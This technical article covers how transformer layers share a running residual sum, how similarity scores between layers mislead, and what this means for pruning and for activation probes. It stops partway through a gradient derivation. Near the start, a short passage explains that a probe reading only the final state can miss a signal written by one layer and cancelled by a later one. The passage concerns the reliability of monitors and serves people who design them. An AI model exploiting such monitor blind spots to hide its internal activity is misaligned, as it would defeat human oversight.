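# Redundancy across residual stream layers and what aggregating many layers hides

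## How the layers of a transformer share one running sum

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It processes text through a stack of layers, from 12 in the smallest version of GPT-2 to more than 90 in some recent models, and each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Because each layer only adds to the sum, the sum usually changes little from one layer to the next. If this similarity means the layers do much the same work, engineers could remove some of them to save computation, and people who monitor a model's internal activity could monitor one summary of all the layers. Whether one summary can adequately represent all the layers depends first on what the running sum contains.

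This matters most to people who build monitors, which are systems that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) or its outputs and flag unwanted behaviour. Many monitors rely on probes, small classifiers trained on activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a score. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold its operator picks.

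### The sum written out

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer applies an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The model adds each block's output to the stream. After the last layer, it turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

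Two terms keep the bookkeeping straight. The state h_l is the residual stream after layer l, and the update f_l is what layer l alone adds, attention and feed-forward together. At one token position,

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

(The attention block also takes in states from other positions, which this notation leaves out.) Substituting the equation into itself, layer by layer, gives

h_L = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + ... + f_L

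where h_0 is the embedding and L is the number of layers. The form is older than the transformer: Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, trace it to the residual networks of 2016, which used it to make very deep image models trainable.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built a way of analysing transformers around this sum. They describe the stream as a channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" by applying a linear map to the stream and "writes" by adding a vector to it. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, credit the idea to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020). On this view, whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such removal in some neurons whose output weights pointed nearly opposite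 to their input weights, so that they would read a direction and write back its negative.

As a toy example, suppose the stream is only three numbers wide and the embedding is (4, 0, 0), ignoring normalisation for now. Layer 1 adds half of the first number to the second. If the second number then exceeds 1, layer 2 adds the excess to the third. If the sum of the second and third numbers then exceeds 2, layer 3 adds the excess to the first.

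| Step | Update | State | Update with layer 1 skipped | State with layer 1 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | (4, 0, 0) | | (4, 0, 0) |
| Layer 1 | (0, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | none | (4, 0, 0) |
| Layer 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (4, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Layer 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (5, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |

In the full run, the embedding and the three updates add up to (5, 2, 1). The states after layers 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The updates, though, are all at right angles to one another. A probe that reads only the third number also clearly distinguishes the two states, returning 0 after layer 1 and 1 after layer 2.

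### What happens to the sum when one term goes

Although the final state is a sum, removing layer 1 does more than subtract its term (0, 2, 0), which would leave (5, 0, 1). The run without layer 1 ends at (4, 0, 0), as shown in the right-hand columns of the table. The second number is no longer above 1 when layer 2 runs, so layer 2 adds nothing, and then layer 3 adds nothing either.

So the final state is additive in the updates, but each update is a function of the updates before it. Write f̃_l and h̃_L for the updates and final state in a run that skips layer s. Then

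h_L − h̃_L = f_s + (the sum of f_l − f̃_l over all layers l after s)

The first term on the right is the direct effect of layer s, which the residual stream carries to the end unchanged. The rest is its indirect effect, which comes from changing what later layers add. In the toy case, the direct effect is (0, 2, 0) and the indirect effect is (1, 0, 1).

Nonlinear layers make the indirect part hard to predict, but it exists even without them. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, write out a three-layer network in which every layer is just a matrix:

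x_3 = x_0 + W_1x_0 + W_2x_0 + W_3x_0 + W_2W_1x_0 + W_3W_1x_0 + W_3W_2x_0 + W_3W_2W_1x_0

Each of the eight terms is one path from input to output. The update of layer 2 is W_2x_0 + W_2W_1x_0, where the second term depends on layer 1. Skipping layer 1 deletes this dependence, along with four of the eight paths. Elhage and colleagues use the same kind of expansion on small attention-only transformers, where it works if the attention pattern (how much each token draws on each other token) is held fixed. Feed-forward blocks can't be expanded this way because they apply a nonlinear function to their input.

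In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the two kinds of effect separately in Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta. In one experiment they skipped a layer and let the change run through all the later layers. In another they subtracted a layer's contribution from the input of each later layer, without passing the resulting changes any further. The second experiment identified pairs of layers in which the later one builds directly on the earlier one, and these pairs were not always adjacent.

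### Normalisation and the size of the stream

In practice, each layer takes in a normalised copy of the state. RMSNorm, now the most common method, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Layer normalisation, the older method, subtracts the mean first.

It matters a good deal where this step sits. The original transformer normalised after each addition, as *Transformers without Tears* (2019) recounts, and that rescales the whole accumulated sum every time, so the plain expansion above does not hold for it. Current language models typically normalise only the input to each block, an arrangement called pre-norm:

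h_l = h_(l-1) + F_l(Norm(h_(l-1)))

Here F_l is the layer's own computation, so the update f_l is F_l applied to the normalised state. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) gives the usual reason for normalising only the layer's input, which is that the additive path then runs uninterrupted through the whole network and training is easier. But the state can grow without limit, and the model needs one more normalisation before it computes its output. This final normalisation divides every update by the size of the total, so removing one update changes the divisor for all the others.

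Pre-norm also separates what a layer computes from how much its output changes the direction of the state. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that a layer's computation depends far more on the state's direction than on its scale. Suppose two tokens have the states (4, 0) and (40, 0). Normalisation maps both to the same vector, so a feed-forward block adds the same update to each, say (0, 3). This update turns the first state by 37 degrees and the second by 4. Figliolia and Millidge's main argument against the standard design is that the layer receives no information about the state's length, so it can match its output to that length only on average over tokens and will tend to overshoot or undershoot for any given token.

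The length of the state, its norm, does tend to grow. Squaring it gives

‖h_l‖² = ‖h_(l-1)‖² + 2 h_(l-1)·f_l + ‖f_l‖²

The last term is never negative, so even an update at right angles to the state makes the state longer. The norm stays down only if updates consistently point against the state. If all updates had equal length and were at right angles to each other, the norm would grow roughly as the square root of depth. It grows faster only if the updates get longer with depth or line up with the state.

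Measurements from 2023 on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, showed much faster growth. The residual stream's norm rose by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, which compounds to nearly fivefold. Most of the other models in the comparison also had long stretches of roughly exponential growth, though in some the norm fell over the last two layers. Part of the cause was that GPT-2 XL's attention weights grew with depth at about the same rate. The explanation offered at the time, a guess that the tests did not settle, was that normalisation makes it hard to erase old content exactly but easy to outweigh it by writing slightly larger new content.

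The 4.5% figure is for one model, and in the same comparison the norm in GPT-2 small grew faster than exponentially. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026), which includes experiments on newer models from Google and Alibaba, also notes that stream norms grow with depth. The size of the updates can't be worked out from the growth rate alone, because it also depends on their direction. If the norm rises by 4.5% and the update points the same way as the state, the update is 4.5% as long as the state. If the update is at a right angle to the state, it is about 30% as long, by the Pythagorean theorem.

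Csordás and colleagues measured the length of each update relative to the state on ten grade-school mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, the state grew quickly and the updates grew more slowly. The ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. They trace the drop to the untrained network, where every block's output has the same expected size, so later blocks start with less influence over a longer state. Training could correct this by enlarging the later weights, but most training recipes include weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Ten problems of one kind are a small, narrow sample, although the paper's appendix shows the main results on other Llama and Qwen models too.

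Researchers disagree about whether the sum's growth is a fault. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, treat it as dilution, because every output enters the sum with a fixed weight of one and each layer's share shrinks as the sum grows. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, take the opposite view. In 16 trained models, they found that the learned gains in the normalisation step grow and rotate with depth, and they read this as a code the network uses to tell its layers apart. They then trained models of 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters with an explicit version of the code. In the largest model, the stream's variance was 4 to 100 times that of the standard design, yet the models reached a lower loss than the standard versions at every size. This is decent evidence that a large stream does no harm by itself. However, their blocks also learned to write larger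 updates, and how far an update turns the state depends on its size relative to the state.

Some of the largest open models have meanwhile given up the plain running sum. In the design of Chen and colleagues, each layer takes in a weighted average of the earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the input. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses it, according to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes another route, which keeps several parallel streams:

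X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

X_l holds all the streams, A_l combines them into one input for the layer, C_l spreads the layer's output back over them, and B_l mixes them. The designers force the rows and columns of B_l to sum to one, which stops the mixing from amplifying the signal. Without that constraint, Xie and colleagues saw amplification peak at a factor of about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model and found mixing close to the identity, so each stream stays mostly separate and keeps something close to the running sum of a single-stream transformer. Even so, *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) cautions that most interpretability methods assume a single stream, as in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and do not transfer directly to models with several.

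### Two meanings of redundancy

Layers can be redundant in two senses. Representational redundancy means that the states at different layers are similar by some measure. Functional redundancy means that a layer can be removed without changing what the model can do. Addition alone produces much of the representational redundancy, because adding an update that is small relative to the state leaves the state similar to what it was before, but it does not guarantee functional redundancy.

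Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B change the stream little and have little influence on what later layers compute, yet matter about as much as earlier layers for predicting the next token. Conversely, a layer could in principle make a large update in directions that no later layer uses, so the states before and after it would differ a lot even though the layer did nothing for the output.

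A monitor needs something else again, namely that the signal it looks for is still present in whatever it reads. For a linear probe with weights w on the final state, the expansion gives

w·h_L = w·h_0 + w·f_1 + w·f_2 + ... + w·f_L

up to the probe's constant term. One set of weights has to serve for every update, and the probe receives only the total. Suppose layer 20 writes something that the probe would score at +3, and layer 30 writes its negative. The probe on the final state gets zero from the pair, although the layers in between had the signal in their input and may have acted on it.

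## Measuring the similarity between neighbouring layers

Claims that layers are redundant usually rest on a similarity score between their states. Each layer adds its output to the previous state, and this addition alone raises the score. A score of 0.99 therefore needs to be compared with the score the network would get if every layer added something different. This baseline depends on the similarity measure, because the common measures ignore different kinds of change.

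### Three similarity scores

Cosine similarity compares two states at the same token position:

cos(h_l, h_(l+1)) = h_l · h_(l+1) / (‖h_l‖ ‖h_(l+1)‖)

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the two vectors. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) chose it for that reason in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*. Vector lengths change so much with depth that, with a score sensitive to length, growth would look like a change of content.

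Two states with a cosine of 0.99 can still differ by a fair amount. The new state is the sum of a part along the old state and a part at right angles to it. The right-angle part, as a share of the new state's length, is √(1 − cos²), which is about 14% at a cosine of 0.99 and about 31% at 0.95. In a stream 4,096 numbers wide, a state spread evenly over all directions has about 1.6% of its length along any one of them, so a 14% component concentrated in a single direction would be roughly nine times as large. Small steps also accumulate. If each of thirty steps has a cosine of 0.99 and adds something in a new direction, the first and last states have a cosine of 0.74.

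Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares two layers over a whole dataset. Put the states of n inputs at one layer into the rows of a matrix X, do the same for the other layer with Y, and subtract each column's mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed this score for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a handy way to think of it. For each layer, write down the dot product between every pair of inputs, and then take the cosine between the two resulting tables. The score is high when inputs that lie close together at one layer also lie close together at the other. It ignores the overall scale of the states and any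 rotation of them. Since it needs many inputs at once, Goel and colleagues ruled it out for comparing single tokens.

Procrustes similarity looks for the rotation R and scale s that bring one layer's states as near as possible to the other's:

1 − min ‖sXR − Y‖²

Here X and Y are again centred, and each has norm 1. Researchers also use the alignment step by itself. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) rotates each layer's states onto those of a target layer to separate changes of basis from the non-linear steps that advance a proof. A more lenient variant allows any linear map instead of a rotation.

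| What the layer does to every state | Cosine | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotates it through a right angle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds one fixed vector | usually below 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretches some directions more than others | usually below 1 | usually below 1 | usually below 1 | 1 |

Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should not discount every difference that a linear map can remove. When a state has at least as many numbers as the dataset has inputs, a linear map can generally fit any target perfectly, so all pairs of layers look alike. They also thought the measure should take into account the relative sizes of directions, since these are similar in networks trained from different random starting points.

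A high score on any measure in the table does not guarantee that a probe trained on one layer will work on the next. Suppose that every state in a dataset begins with a 10, and that the second number is +1 for honest statements and −1 for lies. If the next layer flips the second number's sign, a probe trained on the first layer would get every case wrong on the second. Yet the cosine between (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.98, because the constant 10 dominates it. CKA and Procrustes similarity are both exactly 1, because they remove the constant and are unaffected by rotations and sign flips.

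### From BERT to current language models

Kornblith and colleagues had already seen the effect of addition in a 62-layer residual network for images. States recorded after each addition resembled one another, while activations recorded inside the blocks did not.

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) computed CKA between all pairs of layers in BERT and XLNet, two 12-layer language models, using about 44,000 tokens. Neighbouring layers were highly similar, except for the last pair. The researchers guessed that this was because the final layer is specialised for the training task. They also grouped individual numbers in the states by how strongly their values correlated across words. With a strict threshold, about 95% of the groups stayed within one layer or two adjacent ones. With a looser threshold, they could keep one random member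 of each group, discard 85% of BERT's numbers, and train classifiers on the rest with no loss of average accuracy. They removed the numbers only from the classifiers' input, and BERT itself still ran with all of them.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known figure in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, a similarity of 0.99 between successive layers in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. They call the score a generalised Procrustes similarity, but it allows any linear map, so it is the most lenient measure in the table above. When they subtracted the previous state and scored only what each layer adds, linearity fell sharply. They partly attributed the high original score to the fact that each layer's output has a small norm compared with the stream.

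A high linearity score can come from linear layers or from layers that write short, unpredictable updates. If an update is a tenth as long as the state and no linear map can predict any part of it, the score is still 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 0.99. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting the best linear map to individual feed-forward blocks. It concludes that a block's linearity is learned in training and does not follow from the architecture. Average scores also hide differences between tokens. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found a long tail of errors, meaning that a few tokens went through strongly non-linear changes while most did not.

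In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) compared individual coordinates of the stream as well as whole states. They recorded the last token's state at 64 points in Llama 3.1 8B, before each attention block and each feed-forward block, for 1,000 text samples. For most coordinates, the values at successive points had a correlation above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and the correlation rose with depth. The cosine between successive states also rose, even though the updates got longer, most steeply in the last third of the network. This can happen if the state grows faster than the updates, as Csordás and colleagues found in the 70B version.

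Two papers from 2026 report cosine similarities above 0.95 between adjacent layers, but at different depths. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, found them in the later middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, for example layers 23 to 28, on logic and mathematics problems. They call these layers "idle" and say they add little or no new information. Goel and colleagues found them in layers 1 to 13 of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts from a masked sequence and fills it in over repeated passes. Qwen2.5, an ordinary model that generates text from left to right, had no such plateau.

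The choice of similarity score affects the result even on the same data. *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) compared cosine, CKA and a nearest-neighbour score, which counts how many of each input's eight nearest neighbours stay the same from one layer to another. In speech models that recognise single words, all three showed two blocks of similar layers, one covering the first two-thirds to three-quarters of the network and the other the last four or five layers. The boundary between the blocks was much clearer with CKA and the neighbour score than with cosine.

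### What addition alone produces

Now suppose the stream starts at zero and each layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to all the others, so that no two layers add anything alike. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, so this setup is less artificial than it may sound.

After l layers the squared length of the state is l. The next update is at right angles to everything before it, so h_l · h_(l+1) is also l. Therefore

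cos(h_l, h_(l+1)) = l / (√l · √(l+1)) = √(l/(l+1))

| Layer l | Cosine with the next state | New component, as a share of the next state's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 40 | 0.99 | 16% |

At layer 20 the cosine is about 0.98, even though layer 21 has written something that no earlier layer wrote. Including the embedding as a starting state raises the cosine further. If the embedding is c times as long as one update, l + c² replaces l in the formula. If c = 5, even the first two states have a cosine of 0.98.

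For layers 23 to 28 the baseline is about 0.98, so a layer can exceed Shao and colleagues' threshold of 0.95 while adding something completely new. The layers they label "idle" may still be idle, but exceeding the threshold doesn't establish that. LLaDA's plateau is more informative because it begins where the baseline is low. The baseline is 0.87 at layer 3 and doesn't reach 0.95 until layer 10, so LLaDA's early updates must be short compared with the state or point along it. Goel and colleagues also found that norms grow little through the first 60 to 70% of the layers, which fits short updates.

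The continuity of individual coordinates across layers is also mostly unsurprising, because addition works on each coordinate separately. If a coordinate receives independent contributions of equal variance, its correlation from one step to the next follows the same formula, √(m/(m+1)) after m steps, and passes 0.8 at the second step. Fernando and Guitchounts found the continuity unexpected because nothing in the architecture ties a particular feature to a particular coordinate, but addition can produce it without such a tie.

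### Effective depth

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) built this kind of baseline into a measurement. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, published in September 2026, they reduce all the similarities between a model's layers to one number. Let ρ(k) be the average CKA between states k layers apart. For a model with L layers, the effective depth is

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), summed over k from 1 to L − 1

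The formula's form comes from statistics, where it gives the number of independent observations equivalent to a correlated series. Because the model has L − k pairs of layers at distance k, the formula equals 1 divided by the average entry of the full L-by-L table of CKA values, including each layer's perfect match with itself. If all states are alike, the average is 1 and so is the effective depth. If all are unrelated, only the L self-matches are nonzero, so the average is 1/L and the effective depth is L.

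For orthogonal updates the answer is exact. Suppose all updates have the same covariance matrix Σ and no update correlates with any other. The state at layer i is the sum of i updates and has covariance iΣ. Two states at layers i and j, with i the shallower, have exactly the first i updates in common, so their cross-covariance is also iΣ. Putting these into CKA gives

CKA(h_i, h_j) = i²‖Σ‖² / (i‖Σ‖ · j‖Σ‖) = i/j

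Next, add up the table. Take all the entries in which j is the deeper of the two layers. The values 1/j, 2/j and so on up to (j−1)/j occur twice each, once on either side of the diagonal, and the self-match adds 1, for a total of exactly j. Summing over all layers gives L(L+1)/2, so the average entry is (L+1)/(2L), and

D = 2L/(L+1)

This measure gives an effective depth of 1.94 for a 32-layer model whose layers have nothing in common, and the value never reaches 2 however deep the network is. A reader who saw 1.9 for a 32-layer model might therefore wrongly conclude that 30 of its layers are wasted.

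Gahtan and colleagues first tried the calculation on artificial data. With 32 exactly orthogonal states, the effective depth was within half a percent of 32. With 32 sets of unrelated random states, it was only about 8, because CKA between unrelated data stays above zero in a finite sample. CKA was 0.093 in this test, which used 10,000 samples of 1,024 numbers each. This small upward bias grows with the width of the model relative to the number of samples.

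They then measured sixteen language models on 10,000 passages of educational web text. Before comparing layers, they averaged each passage's states over all token positions at each layer (pooling over tokens), which removed any differences between tokens within a passage.

| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Gap below the orthogonal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 27B | 24 to 64 | 1.08 to 1.34 | 32 to 44% |
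| OLMo-2, 1B to 13B | 16 to 40 | 1.12 to 1.18 | 40 to 41% |
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | 6 to 24 | 1.23 to 1.46 | 23 to 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | −18% |

In fifteen of the sixteen models, the layers' states are more alike than orthogonal updates would make them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average CKA over the whole table is 0.68, compared with 0.52 for the orthogonal-update baseline. Only Gemma 3 12B has layers that look less alike than the baseline.

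Most of the similarity is present before training. Gahtan and colleagues repeated the measurement on networks with random weights and got equally low values. Training raised the effective depth of Llama 3.1 8B from about 1.1 to 1.47, making its layers more distinct, but lowered that of Qwen3.5-4B from 1.5 to 1.09. The model families also differed across checkpoints. The gap in OLMo-2-7B stayed at 40 to 41% between 412 billion and 3.5 trillion training tokens, while in Pythia-1.4B it shrank from 44% at 2 billion tokens to 26% at 300 billion.

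They also weakened the running sum directly by multiplying the stream by a factor below 1 before each addition, in a 12-layer model trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. A factor of 0.75 left the effective depth at about 1.1. A factor of 0.25 raised it to about 3.2, but the model then learned nothing beyond how often each character occurs. This supports the view that the running sum causes the similarity, but the evidence comes from two or three runs per setting on a tiny model, and the result at 0.25 compares a network that learned with one that didn't.

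### Are the updates themselves alike?

The gap below the baseline could arise simply because real updates differ in length and real streams start from an embedding. Gahtan and colleagues therefore computed baselines matched to each model, treating each layer's contribution as a single number of the measured size. All sixteen models still had an effective depth 17 to 77% lower than these baselines predicted, and including the starting state changed little. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the observed effective depth was 3 to 89% higher than predicted across the sixteen models. Similarity between updates is therefore more than enough to explain the gap.

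Updates from neighbouring layers are substantially similar. In the six models with reported values, the average CKA between one layer's update and the next ranged from 0.60 to 0.85, far above the 0.09 for unrelated data. The updates were also not especially short relative to the state, averaging 54% of its length in a 12-layer Pythia model, 37% in Llama 3.1 8B and 18% in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. Orthogonal updates of equal length would average 47%, 31% and 23% at those depths, so the decline with depth is roughly what adding such updates would produce.

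But CKA ignores direction, so it rates an update and its exact negative as identical. Two updates with a high CKA arrange the passages in the same way, but they may repeat each other, write the same information in different directions, or cancel each other out, as some neighbouring layers do. The matched baseline treats all three as repetition, which may be why it predicts too much redundancy.

An appendix to the paper allows a rough check. Gahtan and colleagues recomputed effective depth for seven models on a different collection of text, using cosine in place of CKA, and they read the results as the same pattern. But cosine has its own baseline. Under orthogonal updates, the table's entries become √(i/j), which gives an effective depth of about 1.46 for 32 layers. Of the four 32-layer models in the comparison, three scored above that value and one below, all between 1.3 and 1.7. Under CKA,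 on the same text, all four scored between 1.1 and 1.2, far below the CKA baseline of 1.94.

In these models, the layers' states differ in direction about as much as orthogonal updates would make them, but they arrange the inputs in much more similar ways. The most likely explanation is that successive layers write much of the same information in new directions, although uneven update sizes could also lower the cosine similarity. A linear probe depends on direction, so two layers with high CKA similarity may still need separate probes.

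### A few very large activations can dominate a score

All of these scores give more weight to large values, and language models contain some extremely large activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found individual activations up to 100,000 times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two fixed coordinates of the stream, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text, and they act as constant bias terms. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) adds that these activations stay largely constant through most of the intermediate layers.

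Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the very large activations at the first token to one layer per model. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, where the feed-forward block enlarges the first token's state by a factor of several hundred. Residual connections then carry this vector through the later layers, and its direction hardly changes across layers or inputs. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers at that token is therefore close to 1 in these layers, regardless of what they do at other tokens.

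One oversized token also shapes any statistic computed over a whole sequence. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a lower bound. Stack a sequence's states into a matrix, and let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The matrix's largest singular value σ₁, which measures how much of it lies along a single direction, satisfies

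σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other tokens line up with the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gahtan and colleagues measured a first token about 310 times as long as the others at layer 2. In a passage of 500 tokens, at least 99% of the total squared length then lies along one direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by intervention. In Llama 3 8B, they deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block writes at the first token. The entropy of the representation, which is low when a few directions dominate, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

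CKA is sensitive to dominant directions even without an oversized token. Kornblith and colleagues show that it compares every direction in one layer with every direction in the other and weights each pair by the product of their variances. Suppose half of the variance at each of two layers lies along one shared direction, and the other half is spread evenly over 100 directions that are unrelated across the layers. The CKA is 0.99, even though half of the variance is unrelated. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) treats this dependence on scale as a general weakness of the raw score, since rescaling or duplicating a feature changes the result even when two networks represent the same things.

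Gahtan and colleagues reran their measurement with three separate kinds of control: using only the second token, scaling every token's state to the same length before averaging, and removing the direction with the most variance at each layer.

| Model | First token's length relative to the others, at its peak | Gap as first measured | Second token only | Tokens scaled to equal length | Top direction removed |
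|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 310× | 24% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 203× | 21% | 33% | 42% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11× | −17% | 42% | 34% | 31% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5× | 41% | 35% | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4× | 41% | 16% | 44% | 39% |

In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the large activations made layers look less alike than they are, and every control widened the gap. A spike that appears at one layer and fades near the output makes the layers in between resemble each other, but it also makes them differ from all the layers outside that range. Centring doesn't remove the spike from passage averages, because one huge token counts for more in a short passage than in a long one. In OLMo-2, which has hardly any spike, scaling the tokens changed nothing, but removing the top direction narrowed the gap by about five points, so a dominant direction had slightly inflated the similarity.

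With tokens scaled to equal length, all sixteen models, including Gemma, fall between 30 and 45% below the baseline. Much of the difference between families in the original measurement therefore came from a few oversized tokens. The extra similarity beyond the baseline remains after scaling, and also after the top three directions are removed. The single-token control is the least stable, moving Qwen3.5-9B from 41% to 16% and putting the six-layer Pythia-70M slightly above the baseline.

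The anomaly appears in more than one Gemma model. The 27B version was also above the baseline as first measured, and the 4B version was close to it. A freshly initialised Gemma 3 4B did not show the anomaly and had a gap of about 44%, so the anomaly arises during training. Gahtan and colleagues could not reproduce it by briefly training a small Gemma-style model, and its cause is still unknown.

### What a high score establishes

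A high cosine similarity limits how much a token's state can change direction between layers. At 0.99, most of the old state is still present in the new one, and the part of the new state orthogonal to the old is at most 14% of the new state's length. A high CKA score supports a weaker conclusion, that the largest differences between inputs survive in some form. Neither score measures functional redundancy, so pruning by cosine score has to be tested in experiments that remove the layers.

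Similarity between layers is better evidence that some of them add little when a separate measurement agrees. Kornblith and colleagues made an ordinary convolutional image classifier eight times deeper by repeating its layers, and CKA showed that more than half of the network was nearly the same as the last layer. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's output. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers added nothing for that task.

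Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with an extra penalty that pushed the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers towards 1. The layers became less linear, and average scores on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1 in a model with 650 million parameters and from 41.1 to 42.8 in one with 150 million. They guess that a model forced to keep its states similar does more non-linear computation in its updates. The gains are small and the training data were simple stories and textbooks, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that layers with similar states must be doing less.

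Dalvi and colleagues tested the information in each layer more directly. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of BERT and XLNet and counted the layers whose classifier came within 1% of one trained on all layers together. For word-level tasks such as tagging parts of speech, up to 11 of BERT's layers met this threshold. For sentence-level tasks, which they tested on fine-tuned versions of the models, none of the lower layers met it, and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, no single BERT layer did. Neighbouring layers were highly similar throughout most of BERT, but the number of layers that could each replace the full set depended on the task.

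## Layers as successive refinements of one prediction

Neighbouring states would look alike if each layer revised the same answer instead of computing something new, an idea researchers call iterative inference. If it were right, a monitor could safely read one late layer, since that layer would hold an improved version of what earlier layers held. If different layers instead carry out different steps, some intermediate results may be readable only partway through the network. Much of the evidence for iterative inference fits both possibilities.

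### Origins in image networks

By 2016 researchers knew that they could delete or reorder most layers of a residual image network with little loss of accuracy. This was puzzling, because if each layer built a new representation from the previous one, deleting a layer should have ruined the next layer's input. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) offered an explanation. These networks have several stages, and all states within a stage have the same size. The paper proposes that the first layer of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the stage's other layers improve the estimate without changing what each number stands for. On this account, a new kind of representation appears only when a new stage begins.

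They stated the idea as an equation. Let a_k be the value of some feature after layer k of a stage, and A the value it is converging to. Every layer should be right on average over inputs:

E[a_k − A] = 0

Subtracting one layer's version of this equation from the next layer's shows that each update must average to zero. Greff and colleagues tested this prediction in a 50-layer network on 5,000 images. The mean error was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from layer to layer. The last stage underestimated its final values.

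The shrinking spread is weak evidence of refinement, because addition alone can produce it. If we use the stage's last output in place of A, the error after layer k is minus the sum of the remaining updates. If those updates are independent and have equal variance, the error's spread is proportional to the square root of the number of layers left, so it falls steadily even if no layer refines anything. The zero mean is a more specific prediction, although Greff and colleagues note that the normalisation used in such networks already makes it likely.

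### The gradient argument

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement by its effect on the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Write loss(h) for the loss that results from applying the network's final classifier to a state h, and g for the gradient of that loss at h, which points in the direction of steepest increase. For a small update f,

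loss(h + f) ≈ loss(h) + f · g

An update that points against the gradient has a negative dot product with it and so lowers the loss. Applying the approximation layer by layer, from layer i to the last layer L, gives

loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_i) + f_(i+1) · g_i + f_(i+2) · g_(i+1) + ... + f_L · g_(L-1)

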